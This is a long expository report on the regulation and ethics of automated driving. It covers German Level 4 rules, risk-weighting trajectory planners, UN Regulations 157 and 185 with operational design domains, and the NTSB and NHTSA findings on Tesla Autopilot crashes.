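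If the software cannot proceed for some other reason, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre instead of approving one. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and, if it would endanger anybody, refuse it and remain in or return to a safe stop. The supervisor can therefore excuse a breach of the traffic rules but cannot override the software's refusal on safety grounds. The Act also requires the vehicle to stop if the radio link fails.

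The ordinance requires the supervisor to have a technical qualification in a field such as mechanical or automotive engineering, training from the vehicle's maker, a driving licence and a reasonably clean driving record. Assistants may help if they have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade and have completed training that ends with simulated breakdowns. Before ending a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what caused it and whether it was necessary.

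This divides the work sensibly when there is time and the car can stop without doing harm, because someone who can understand why a rule exists makes the difficult decision about when to depart from it. But the supervisor relies on what the vehicle transmits. If the software has failed to detect a child beside the van, the supervisor may miss the child too and judge the proposal safe.

### What the law leaves to the machine

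As with remote assistance generally, the machine must first detect that it needs help, which here means finding no lawful way forward. It must also handle every emergency that leaves no time for a call. If somebody runs out from behind the van, the software must brake or swerve within a fraction of a second.

The Act ranks human life above property, but this doesn't settle how to weigh a small risk to life against certain damage to property. Suppose a car can avoid a falling branch either by scraping a row of parked cars or by moving into the next lane, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a motorcyclist. If the priority of life is absolute, the car must scrape the parked cars, however expensive the damage. Yet most drivers take risks of that size with other people's lives in ordinary traffic, just to arrive sooner. The ordinance calls for weighing risks, which suggests that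 small probabilities count for less than large ones, but it gives no rate for trading one risk against another. Engineers still have to choose that rate, as they had to choose how heavily to weigh hitting somebody in the earlier example of the parked van.

The Act also has no rule on whether two lives outweigh one. The number of people in danger is not a personal characteristic of any of them, so the wording seems to permit software that takes that number into account. The commission's ban on offsetting victims supports the opposite conclusion.

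A collision that bruises a 25-year-old may kill an 85-year-old, so harm estimates would be more accurate if they included age. But in a choice between two lives, a car using those estimates would steer towards the younger person, in effect weighting people by age. The prohibition prevents this but makes the estimates somewhat less accurate. It applies only when danger to life is unavoidable, and does not appear to stop a car from slowing down and leaving extra room as it passes somebody it detects with a walking frame.

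### No permit by April 2026

These rules have had little use. On 27 April 2026 the KBA confirmed that no vehicle in Germany held an operating permit corresponding to Level 4, according to the parliamentary research service's *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026). The KBA had approved two Level 3 systems, one from Mercedes-Benz for up to 95 km/h and one from BMW for up to 60 km/h. These come under older sections of the Act. Both makers announced in early 2026 that they would drop the systems, reportedly because of high cost and weak demand. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen were still aiming to put driverless taxis into service in Germany in 2026.

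Driverless vehicles run in trials in many German cities, but under separate permits. The KBA can exempt a trial from section 1e, which contains the accident rule and the duty to stop before breaking the law. A trial of a driverless function must also have a technical supervisor on site, so these trials may reveal little about how well a remote supervisor would manage. There seems to be almost no evidence from regular service on whether the German scheme works.

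The research service found that studies and companies mostly blame the lack of internationally harmonised rules, since a maker cannot recover its costs from sales in Germany alone. A European type approval is possible, but so far only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom also objects that adding neighbouring streets to an operating area can amount to a whole new approval. It asks for a simpler procedure where the use and the safety concept stay the same. That is reasonable for a street much like those already approved, though somebody still has to check that it is. Bitkom also wants the law to let a company, and not only a natural person, be the technical supervisor. This would make staffing easier, but it might make it less clear who had judged that a car could safely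 cross the line.

### A planner that distributes risk

The German rules set priorities but don't provide the numbers that software needs. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) showed one way to supply them in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. They published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023 and released the code as open source.

A trajectory is the path that a car will follow over the next few seconds and its speed at each point. The planner generates many candidates and compares them. For each one, it predicts where other road users may be and how probable each position is. It calculates the chance of a collision with each road user from the overlap between those positions and the car's own. It then estimates how badly a collision would hurt the people involved, which depends on factors such as speed, mass and whether they are inside a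 vehicle. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm. For example, if a trajectory has a 2% chance of hitting a cyclist, and a collision at that speed has a 50% chance of seriously injuring them, the cyclist's risk of serious injury is 1%.

The planner gives each candidate a cost and selects the one with the lowest. Five ethical principles shape the choice:

- Overall risk: the total across all road users should be as small as possible.
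- Priority for the worst-off: the person in the worst position counts for more.
- Equal treatment: the risks to different people should not lie far apart.
- Responsibility: it matters who brought the danger about.
- Maximum acceptable risk: there is a ceiling on what a trajectory may impose on anybody.

The planner mostly handles ordinary traffic, where moving half a metre to the left lowers one person's small risk and raises another's. This fits Roff's account of how vehicles decide, except that the designers have stated how the planner should share the risks.

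Geisslinger and colleagues showed how the planner behaves in selected scenarios and analysed the effects of the principles across 2,000 simulated ones. A simulation on this scale can show whether the software distributes risk as its designers intended. It is weaker evidence about injuries, because the results depend on the same kinds of model that the planner uses to choose. If the harm model underestimates how badly a van at 30 km/h would injure a cyclist, the planner will pass too close and the calculated risk will still be low.

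Later work has either kept the basic method or taken a rival approach. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) keeps it, assigning a risk value to each road user and choosing the trajectory with the lowest cost. Its version is meant to improve on Geisslinger's model, partly by making better predictions with a neural network designed for sequences. The paper also describes rival approaches, such as Pickering and D'Souza's navigation algorithm for highways, which starts from deontological ethics, the view that some duties hold regardless of the total outcome.

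*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) evaluates trajectories by how well they fit people's reasons, drawing on the idea of meaningful human control behind the moral ODD. This takes in considerations that a sum of injury risks leaves out. For example, a cyclist may have good reason to object to a car that follows a metre behind her for ten minutes, even if it would never hit her. But engineers must then put a number on that objection without any crash statistics to base it on.

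### Two paths past a cyclist

An example with invented figures shows how much the choice of principle matters. A car must pass a cyclist on a narrow road while a lorry approaches. Path A keeps well away from the lorry but close to the cyclist, and path B runs nearer the middle of the road. The figures are each person's risk of serious injury, with the lorry driver's risk set to zero for simplicity.

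| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Total risk | Worst individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

A planner that minimises total risk selects path A. One that minimises the worst individual risk selects path B, as does one designed only to equalise risk. If the same situation arose 100,000 times, path A would injure 200 passengers and 1,000 cyclists, while path B would injure 700 of each. Choosing B would injure 300 fewer cyclists but 500 more passengers.

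Both choices are defensible. Every injury matters equally to the person who suffers it, which favours A. But on path A the cyclist bears five times the risk, even though the passenger, not the cyclist, gains from the journey, which favours B.

A planner can combine the two principles by adding the total risk to the worst individual risk multiplied by a weight, w, and choosing the path with the lower score. Path A then scores 1.2 + 1.0w, and path B scores 1.4 + 0.7w. These are equal when w is two-thirds, so the planner takes path A below that value and path B above it. Somebody has to choose w, and a small change near two-thirds can switch the car from one path to the other.

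Errors in the estimates can matter just as much. If the cyclist's true risk on path A is 0.8% instead of 1.0%, the planner should take path A unless w is greater than 4. A slightly wrong prediction of how much the cyclist wobbles could therefore determine which path the planner takes, even if a team had spent months debating whether w should be 1 or 2.

The other principles can override the weight. A ceiling of 0.8% on any person's risk rules out path A, whatever the total. A ceiling of 0.5% rules out both paths, and if the car is moving too fast to stop, the planner needs another rule to choose between them. Responsibility can reverse the result. If the cyclist has ridden through a red light, and the designers count her risk at half for that reason, it becomes 0.5% on path A and 0.35% on path B. Path A now has both the lower total and the lower worst individual risk.

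Such a discount probably does not breach the German ban on weighting people by personal characteristics, because running a red light is conduct. But the software would detect only a bicycle in the junction, not whether the cyclist's brakes had failed or whether she was nine years old and had followed her father across.

German law does not seem to settle the choice between the paths either. On path A the planner counts both people equally, so it does not rank the cyclist's protection below the passenger's, and on path B both face the same risk. The commission's acceptance of programming that reduces the number of injuries somewhat supports path A. Its rule against sacrificing people who did not create the risk might support path B, though a cyclist is also part of the traffic, so the rule may not apply.

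### Who should set the weights

If nobody else sets the weights, manufacturers will, and they have a reason to favour the passenger because the passenger is their customer. Etzioni and Etzioni would leave such choices to the owner, but the cyclist would then have as little say as the pedestrian had. A legislature has a better claim to decide how people should share danger on public roads, but it cannot sensibly debate whether w should be 0.6 or 0.7.

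The best candidate is probably a regulator that works within principles set by law and publishes its decisions. Even then, prescribing a weight would not be enough, because the same w can produce different driving in two cars whose software estimates harm differently. The regulator would do better to prescribe behaviour, such as how much room a car must leave a cyclist at a given speed. The German ordinance already requires makers to submit a catalogue of test scenarios, from which the KBA selects, and to give the KBA access to their software and algorithms on request. The KBA could add situations like the two paths and require each maker to disclose which path its car takes.

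Whether such a planner reasons morally depends on how broadly moral reasoning is defined. It comes close to an explicit ethical agent on Moor's scale. It can also respond sensibly to a street layout that nobody imagined, which a list of programmed responses could not do. To that extent, it meets the demand for artificial moral agents that can act in situations their designers did not foresee.

But people chose the principles, the weights and the definition of harm, and the planner cannot evaluate those choices. If the weights produce a result that everybody would reject, the planner will still carry it out. It can handle new combinations of the considerations it was given, but it cannot detect that one is missing. Suppose a passenger falls seriously ill and needs to reach a hospital. Her illness changes none of the collision risks, so the planner will drive exactly as before unless somebody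 programmed it to account for illness. If a blocked road then forced the car to stop and request help, a technical supervisor who learned of her condition could take it into account.

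## UN rules that set the domain and what a careful driver could prevent

German law ranks the harms a car may cause when some harm is unavoidable. United Nations vehicle rules mostly avoid such a ranking by confining an automated system to roads where hard choices should be rare. The standard for judging a collision is then whether a careful driver could have prevented it. That depends largely on reaction times and brakes, so engineers can test much of it on a track.

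The clearest example is UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems keep a vehicle in its lane on a motorway and control its speed without the driver's supervision. They are Level 3 systems, so the driver must be ready to take over on request.

### A domain written into law

The original version of *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) came into force on 22 January 2021. It limited the system to roads that pedestrians and cyclists may not use and that have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. It also capped the system's speed at 60 km/h, so on motorways it could be used mostly in traffic jams.

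In September 2020, four months before the regulation took effect, Germany proposed raising the cap to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The amended version, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows that speed. Above 60 km/h, the system must be able to change lanes to reach a stopping place. A car that stops in its own lane is a nuisance in a traffic jam, but on a fast-moving motorway another vehicle may hit it from behind.

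SAE International's vocabulary leaves the operational design domain (ODD) to the manufacturer. Under the UN rules, regulators set the outer boundary and the manufacturer can only narrow it, for example by declaring a lower top speed because the sensors don't reach far enough ahead.

The driver's condition is also part of the boundary. The system must detect at least two signs within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it cannot, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds it asks them to take over. It also asks them to take over if they leave the seat for more than a second or unbuckle the seat belt. A driver might therefore be able to watch a film on the car's screen, if national law allows it, but could not sleep.

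### From takeover request to stop

When the system can no longer continue, the regulation prescribes a sequence:

1. The system asks the driver to take over, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. If it knew about the event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before reaching it. If it did not, it must ask as soon as it detects the event.
2. It carries on driving in the meantime. After four seconds at most, it makes the warning more insistent.
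3. If the driver has not responded, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, the regulation's name for an automatic stop. This normally starts no sooner than ten seconds after the request, but can start at once after a severe failure.
4. It switches on the hazard lights and slows down, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.

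The car then stays where it is until a person moves it, and the system remains unavailable until somebody restarts the engine.

At 130 km/h a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 163 metres, so the car needs 524 metres to stop. At 60 km/h it needs about 200. The regulation lists roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings as events that may not be known in advance. A car that detects roadworks 200 metres ahead at 130 km/h will reach them in under six seconds unless it slows down. The driver may still be turning from the film to the road. If the lane is blocked, the system must then brake by itself, even though it has already requested that the driver take over.

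The regulation also requires the system to recognise all situations in which it must hand back control. In the earlier model of risk, this amounts to requiring *d*, the chance of detecting an exit from the domain, to be 100%. The manufacturer declares the types of situation that trigger a request to take over, and the testers can check those, but they have no comparable way to check for a type the manufacturer left out.

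### Which cut-ins a car must avoid

While the system is active, it must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For one common danger, a slower vehicle cutting in ahead, the regulation turns preventability into a formula. Time to collision is the gap between the two vehicles divided by the difference in their speeds. The automated car must avoid the collision if

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

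where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The measurement applies at the moment when the outside of the intruding vehicle's front tyre crosses a line 0.3 metres past the lane marking. Two other conditions must hold. The intruding vehicle has to keep a constant speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.

The formula matches a car that keeps its speed for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at a constant 6 metres per second squared until the speeds are equal. The gap shrinks by 0.35v metres before the braking starts. The braking takes v/6 seconds, during which the difference in speed falls steadily from v to zero. That difference averages v/2, so the gap shrinks by another v²/12 metres. Adding the two distances and dividing by v gives the right-hand side of the formula.

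| Difference in speed | Time to collision at the threshold | Gap at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 2.85 s | 85.5 m |

Suppose a van cuts in front of the car while travelling 10 metres per second more slowly. The formula requires the car to avoid the van if the gap is 12 metres, but not if it is 10 metres. At 10 metres, a car that braked exactly as the formula assumes would hit the van with a speed difference of about 4.7 metres per second. A car that braked after the same delay at 9 metres per second squared, which is possible on a dry road with good tyres, would not hit it.

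The threshold is therefore a standard of skill that regulators chose, and it requires less than brakes can achieve. A separate clause requires the car to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. That seems to cover the van at 10 metres, but an authority would find it harder to prove a breach of that clause than of the formula.

For situations with no specific rule, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. The regulation offers two mathematical models of such a driver as guidance. As *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains, the models cover three types of motorway event and identify the scenarios in which the system should avoid an accident. In both models, the driver can only brake, so they may class a collision as unpreventable even if a driver could have avoided it by swerving.

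This works as well as it does because of the domain. On a road with no crossing traffic and hardly any pedestrians, the usual danger is something slower ahead, and braking is usually the right response. The question of whom to protect seldom comes up there. It would come up more often on a shopping street, where no formula based on speed and distance could predict how likely a child is to run after a ball.

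### Collisions that nobody could prevent

Under the United Nations regulation, the system is not required to avoid every collision below the threshold. It still must not switch itself off or change its strategy unreasonably, so a manufacturer cannot have the car hand over to the driver half a second before impact. The system must also minimise the risks to its occupants and other road users. The regulation does not specify how to weigh one group's risk against the other's, or whether two people count for more than one.

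Under the UN rules, a car may cross a lane marking in an emergency only if that is at least as safe as braking, both for its occupants and for other road users, and it must not cause a collision with another road user in its predicted path. A car that is about to hit a stationary lorry therefore may not save its passengers by driving into a motorcyclist in the next lane. This settles a version of the trolley problem in much the same way as the German commission's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people, but without mentioning ethics.

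The rule is less clear when the harm is only a possibility. Suppose that swerving would cut the passenger's risk of serious injury from 5% to 1% but raise the motorcyclist's from zero to 0.5%, so that the total risk falls from 5% to 1.5%. The car may swerve if "at least as safe" applies to everybody together, but it has to brake and accept the higher total if the phrase applies to each person separately. The wording supports either reading, so engineers must choose, as they had to between the two paths past the cyclist.

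Pedestrians may not use these roads, but the system must still avoid hitting one who crosses in plain view, at up to 5 km/h and close to the middle of the car's path. This duty applies only when the car is travelling at 60 km/h or less. At higher speeds, the system need only have strategies to reduce the risk of a collision. Someone who leaves a broken-down car and walks across the motorway is therefore least protected at the higher speeds that the 2023 version added.

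Even motorway driving requires some social understanding. Drivers in a jam may have to move aside to form a corridor for an ambulance. The system may leave its lane for this only where traffic rules or the common practice of other road users call for it. In a country where custom matters more than the written rule, the system has to tell from the movements of nearby cars whether they are making way or just avoiding a pothole.

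### The two instruments of June 2026

No formula like the one for cut-ins could cover most of the dangers on a city street. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible for Regulation 157, adopted rules for automated driving systems (ADS) in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

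The forum adopted the same requirements twice because its members belong to two different treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer approved in one can sell in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for this recognition, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The requirements appear as UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 agreement and as a Global Technical Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 26, under the 1998 agreement.

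Neither UN Regulation 185 nor the Global Technical Regulation yet determines whether a car may be sold. The United Nations (2026) sent governments the draft of Regulation 185 on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of that notice, it will be adopted and enter into force, probably in late January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation must be written into a country's law before it applies there. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), governments are expected to begin that process for all or part of such a regulation, and any government that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

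The new rules keep the careful driver as a standard. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* reports that the January draft referred to a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer has to describe the operational design domain (ODD), as the rules don't fix one for all vehicles in advance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which gives guidance for the rules, ties the ODD to the individual ADS feature, so a car with a motorway feature and a parking feature would have a separate ODD for each.

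The manufacturer then has to show that the system is safe within that ODD, mainly through a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The law firm Sidley notes, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that the draft relied on a safety case instead of a single measure of performance. To take an invented example, a manufacturer might claim that its taxi is acceptably safe at junctions in one city. It would divide the claim into parts, such as detecting cyclists at night and yielding to them, and support each part with evidence from simulation, a test track and public roads. An assessor would look for gaps, such as a night test in which every cyclist had lights.

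The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, the organisation and procedures it uses to find and deal with hazards. For instance, if a test driver reports that the taxi brakes late for dark-coloured bicycles, somebody must have the job of investigating and the authority to delay a release. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report safety problems. In principle, authorities can then compare the safety case with what happens on the road.

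Some features need a "fallback user" who can take over at the edge of the ODD, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of the proposals by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. The system must check that this person is ready before handing over control. If they do not respond, it must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' counterpart of the minimal risk condition. Features without a fallback user must reach a safe state themselves.

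The monitoring may miss some of the harm that this fallback does. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place, or conflicts with other traffic on the way to a stop. A taxi that stopped across a fire station's exit would then count as having reached its mitigated risk condition. The forum amended the fallback requirements again in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so the final text may be better on this. If it isn't, regulators will have poor figures on how much harm the fallback does when it works as designed, even though they will have good figures on how often it fails.

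The drafting group's status report, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists other matters the first versions do not address, including remote assistance and a common taxonomy for describing ODDs. Without a common taxonomy, an assessor may struggle to tell whether two manufacturers that exclude "heavy rain" are excluding the same weather.

The 2026 rules can cover many more kinds of road than Regulation 157, but they depend much more on the assessor's judgement. Two authorities may reach different conclusions from the same 1,000-page safety case, whereas they should get the same answer when they apply Regulation 157's cut-in formula to the same test. Under the 1958 agreement, the more lenient authority's approval is valid in the other's country. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework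 and warned against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

### How engineers write down a domain

A safety case is only as clear as the operational design domain (ODD) it refers to. ISO 34503, the standard for writing ODDs, sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery covers fixed features such as lanes, junctions and tunnels, and temporary structures such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed. Each group is divided into narrower attributes, so "bad weather" becomes separate entries for rainfall, snow and wind, preferably with numbers.

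Mathematically, each attribute is a set of possible values, and a complete description takes one value from each set. The ODD is a subset of all the descriptions. A simple ODD might contain every description in which the road is a motorway, the rainfall is below 10 millimetres an hour and the speed is at most 130 km/h. A more careful one makes the limits depend on each other, for example by allowing 130 km/h on a dry road but only 80 km/h once the rain exceeds 2 millimetres an hour. Software can check a definition in this form and find contradictions that a reader would miss in ordinary prose.

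Experts usually define a system's operating conditions before anybody builds it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) is part of research that instead derives the conditions from data. The crudest method takes the lowest and highest recorded value of each attribute. If a fleet has driven in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour and at speeds of up to 130 km/h, the derived domain includes both extremes together, even if no car ever drove that fast in rain that heavy. A better method estimates how densely the records cover each combination and excludes the thinly covered ones. With either method, somebody still has to check whether the system drove safely in the recorded conditions.

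Other approaches use probabilities, because a car never knows its conditions exactly. Suppose the ODD ends at 10 millimetres of rain an hour, and the car's sensor has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre an hour. If the sensor reads 9, the chance that the car is inside its domain is about 84%, ignoring any other information about the weather. If the designers want to be 99% sure, the car has to treat any reading above about 7.7 as an exit from the domain. It will then often fall back when the rain is within the limit.

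Risk also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a car has one serious failure per 10 million miles in light rain and one per 100,000 miles in heavy rain, and both conditions are inside its ODD. In a city where 1% of its wet miles are in heavy rain, it will have about two failures per 10 million wet miles. In a city where the share is 10%, it will have about 11. The risk is more than five times as high in the second city, even though the ODD and the car's driving ability are the same. A manufacturer that moves its cars to a new city therefore needs to compare the weather as well as the list of permitted conditions.

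### Nearly ten million combinations

Suppose an ODD has ten attributes with five possible values each, which makes 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. If a simulator takes one minute per combination, testing each one once would take more than 18 years, though a thousand simulators could do it in a week. An eleventh attribute with five values would multiply the time by five. Real ODDs have many more than ten attributes, and testing each combination once gives little information about a failure that occurs one time in a thousand.

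Engineers can leave out impossible combinations, such as heavy snow at 30°C, and concentrate on the common or dangerous ones. They can also choose tests so that every pair of values from different attributes appears in at least one test. Ten attributes with five values each give 45 pairs of attributes and 25 pairs of values for each, or 1,125 pairs of values. Since each test covers 45 of them, a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough.

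The saving depends on failures needing no more than two conditions. A camera might detect the lane in low sun on a wet road, and in low sun with worn lane markings, but lose it when all three conditions occur together. There are 15,000 possible combinations of three values, and each test includes 120, so 40 tests could cover at most 4,800, less than a third. Engineers have to judge which combinations might matter, with little help from the list of attributes.

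### What nobody thought to list

More computing power would help with combinations of listed attributes, but not with an attribute that is missing from the list. Suppose a car meets a lorry carrying traffic lights, some of which catch the sun and appear to be lit. On every listed attribute, such as road type, weather, traffic density and vehicle type, this lorry matches thousands that the car has followed safely. A boundary that depends only on the listed attributes, however carefully it is set, must put all of these situations inside the domain or all of them outside.

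The attribute missing from an operational design domain (ODD) can be an ordinary one. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that in April 2026 WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed a correction to the guidance on safety cases because an ODD contains no definition of traffic behaviour. Two cities with the same roads, weather and traffic density could then fit the same ODD, even if drivers in one let merging cars in and drivers in the other close the gap. A list of attributes also reflects the setting it was written for. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) proposes a separate framework for farm machinery, where a taxonomy written for roads might omit the height of the crop that hides a person from the sensors.

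Even if the definition excluded everything it did not expressly include, the car would still have to detect that it had left the domain. The lorry's strange load would be outside the domain, but the car's software has no category for it. Expressly excluding "unusual objects" has the same weakness, because the software would have to judge what counts as unusual. If it were too sensitive, the car would stop for harmless loads, such as a sofa on another car's roof.

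Monitoring after launch can find omissions that testing missed. If something unforeseen happens once in 10 million miles, a manufacturer that tests for a million miles has about a 10% chance of encountering it. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year will encounter it about five times a year. The manufacturer can then add it to the list, but passengers and bystanders will already have been exposed to the risk. The manufacturer may also miss the first few occurrences, since a car that brakes for no apparent reason and hits nobody might not trigger a report.

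Regulation 157 covers unlisted cases with a general clause about a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver would see that the lights on the lorry were cargo and keep going, even if neither she nor her instructor had ever considered such a load. An authority can use the clause to judge the car after it has stopped on the motorway, but the clause contains no method for building software that understands what a lorry is for.

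## Tesla's driver assistance and a domain the car did not enforce

Listing the right conditions achieves little if the system still works outside them. UN Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 system to hand back control when it reaches the edge of its domain. US federal rules have no such requirement for Level 2 driver assistance, so a maker can describe suitable roads in the owner's manual and still let the driver switch the system on almost anywhere. Tesla did this with Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, a lane-keeping feature.

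### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, near Williston in Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the car's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that can recommend changes but not order them, investigated the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car was doing 74 mph in a 65 mph zone, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

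The road, US Highway 27A, has four lanes and an earth median, and side roads join it at ordinary junctions. In one passage of the manual, Tesla said Autosteer was intended only for "highways and limited-access roads". In another, it specified freeways and highways that drivers enter and leave by ramps. The second description excludes US Highway 27A, but a driver who had read only the first could reasonably have thought the road qualified.

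The limit mattered because Autopilot was not designed to detect a vehicle crossing its path. Using it only on roads with ramps, where hardly anything crosses, made up for that.

The NTSB divides Autopilot's limits into hard constraints, which the car imposes, and soft constraints, which are cautions to the driver. Road type was already partly a hard constraint, because it determined Autopilot's maximum speed. Earlier in the trip, the driver had used a two-lane road with no central divider, which the software classed as "non-preferred", limiting Autopilot to 5 mph above the speed limit. The software classed US Highway 27A as "preferred" and would have allowed 90 mph. Autopilot remained available on both roads, although neither met the stricter description in the manual. The car had the map data it needed to act on leaving its domain, but the chance that it would do so, *d* in the earlier model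 of risk, was close to zero.

The car's check on the driver's attention, which measured small forces on the steering wheel, was also weak. Autopilot ran for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds in that time. It displayed seven warnings, but he never ignored one long enough for the system to shut down.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. It said Autopilot's design also contributed, by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying the system "worked as designed" but gave the driver far too much leeway.

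The NTSB then asked Tesla and five other makers to add safeguards that limit driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, to develop a way to verify that the makers had done so.

### How Tesla and the regulator answered

Five of the six makers told the NTSB what they were doing about the recommendation, but Tesla did not formally reply. It had already changed Autopilot in September 2016 to warn drivers sooner and to disable Autosteer after three warnings, for an hour or until the next restart. Road type now affected when the warnings came, but drivers could still use the system on any road with adequate lane markings.

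According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Tesla said during a later investigation that limits on the operational design domain "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems", because the driver decides where conditions are acceptable. The company said that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take over.

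NHTSA declined the other recommendation. It had no plans to develop a verification method and said it would use its enforcement powers if it identified a safety defect. The NTSB called this approach misguided because it relied on waiting for problems to occur. NHTSA's first investigation of Autopilot, prompted by the Williston crash, had closed in January 2017 without finding a safety defect.

In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was doing 68 mph in a 55 mph zone. The collision was the same kind as at Williston, and so was the road, with more than 34 roads and private driveways joining it within the surrounding five miles. The NTSB concluded that the crash might not have happened if NHTSA had verified that carmakers were enforcing their limits on where the systems could operate.

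Two other crashes that the NTSB investigated are weaker evidence for enforcing the domain. In January 2018 a Tesla hit a fire engine in Culver City, California. Two months later, another steered out of its lane in Mountain View and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph, while its driver was probably playing a game on his phone. Both cars were on freeways, where a restriction by road type would have allowed Autopilot. Enforcement could have prevented the two collisions with crossing lorries, but the drivers in all four crashes had stopped supervising the system.

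The NTSB repeated its recommendation to Tesla in 2020. In October 2021 the NTSB's new chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the company had still not responded after four years, according to PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021).

### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

By then NHTSA had opened a second investigation, after a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles at the scene of earlier accidents. In June 2022 it expanded the investigation into an engineering analysis, EA22-002. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles, all on controlled-access highways. In the crashes with available video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

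NHTSA had also examined a wider group of crashes. In about a quarter of the 106 it could assess, the main factor appeared to be use in conditions that Tesla's manual warned about. These included rain, snow, ice and poor visibility, as well as roads without limited access. If that share is typical, perfectly enforcing every limit in the manual would have prevented at most about a quarter of such crashes, and a limit based on maps alone would have prevented fewer.

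NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) classifies them as follows.

| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
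| Test version of Full Self-Driving in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Not enough data | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the first three rows, which add up to 467 crashes. The 13 fatal crashes among them killed 14 people.

These categories describe how each car crashed, so they do not show how many of the 467 crashes happened on roads outside the domain. The closest figure is the 145 crashes (31%) on slippery roads, which NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes as happening in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations. A map would not have stopped any of them, because it shows the type of road but not whether the road is wet.

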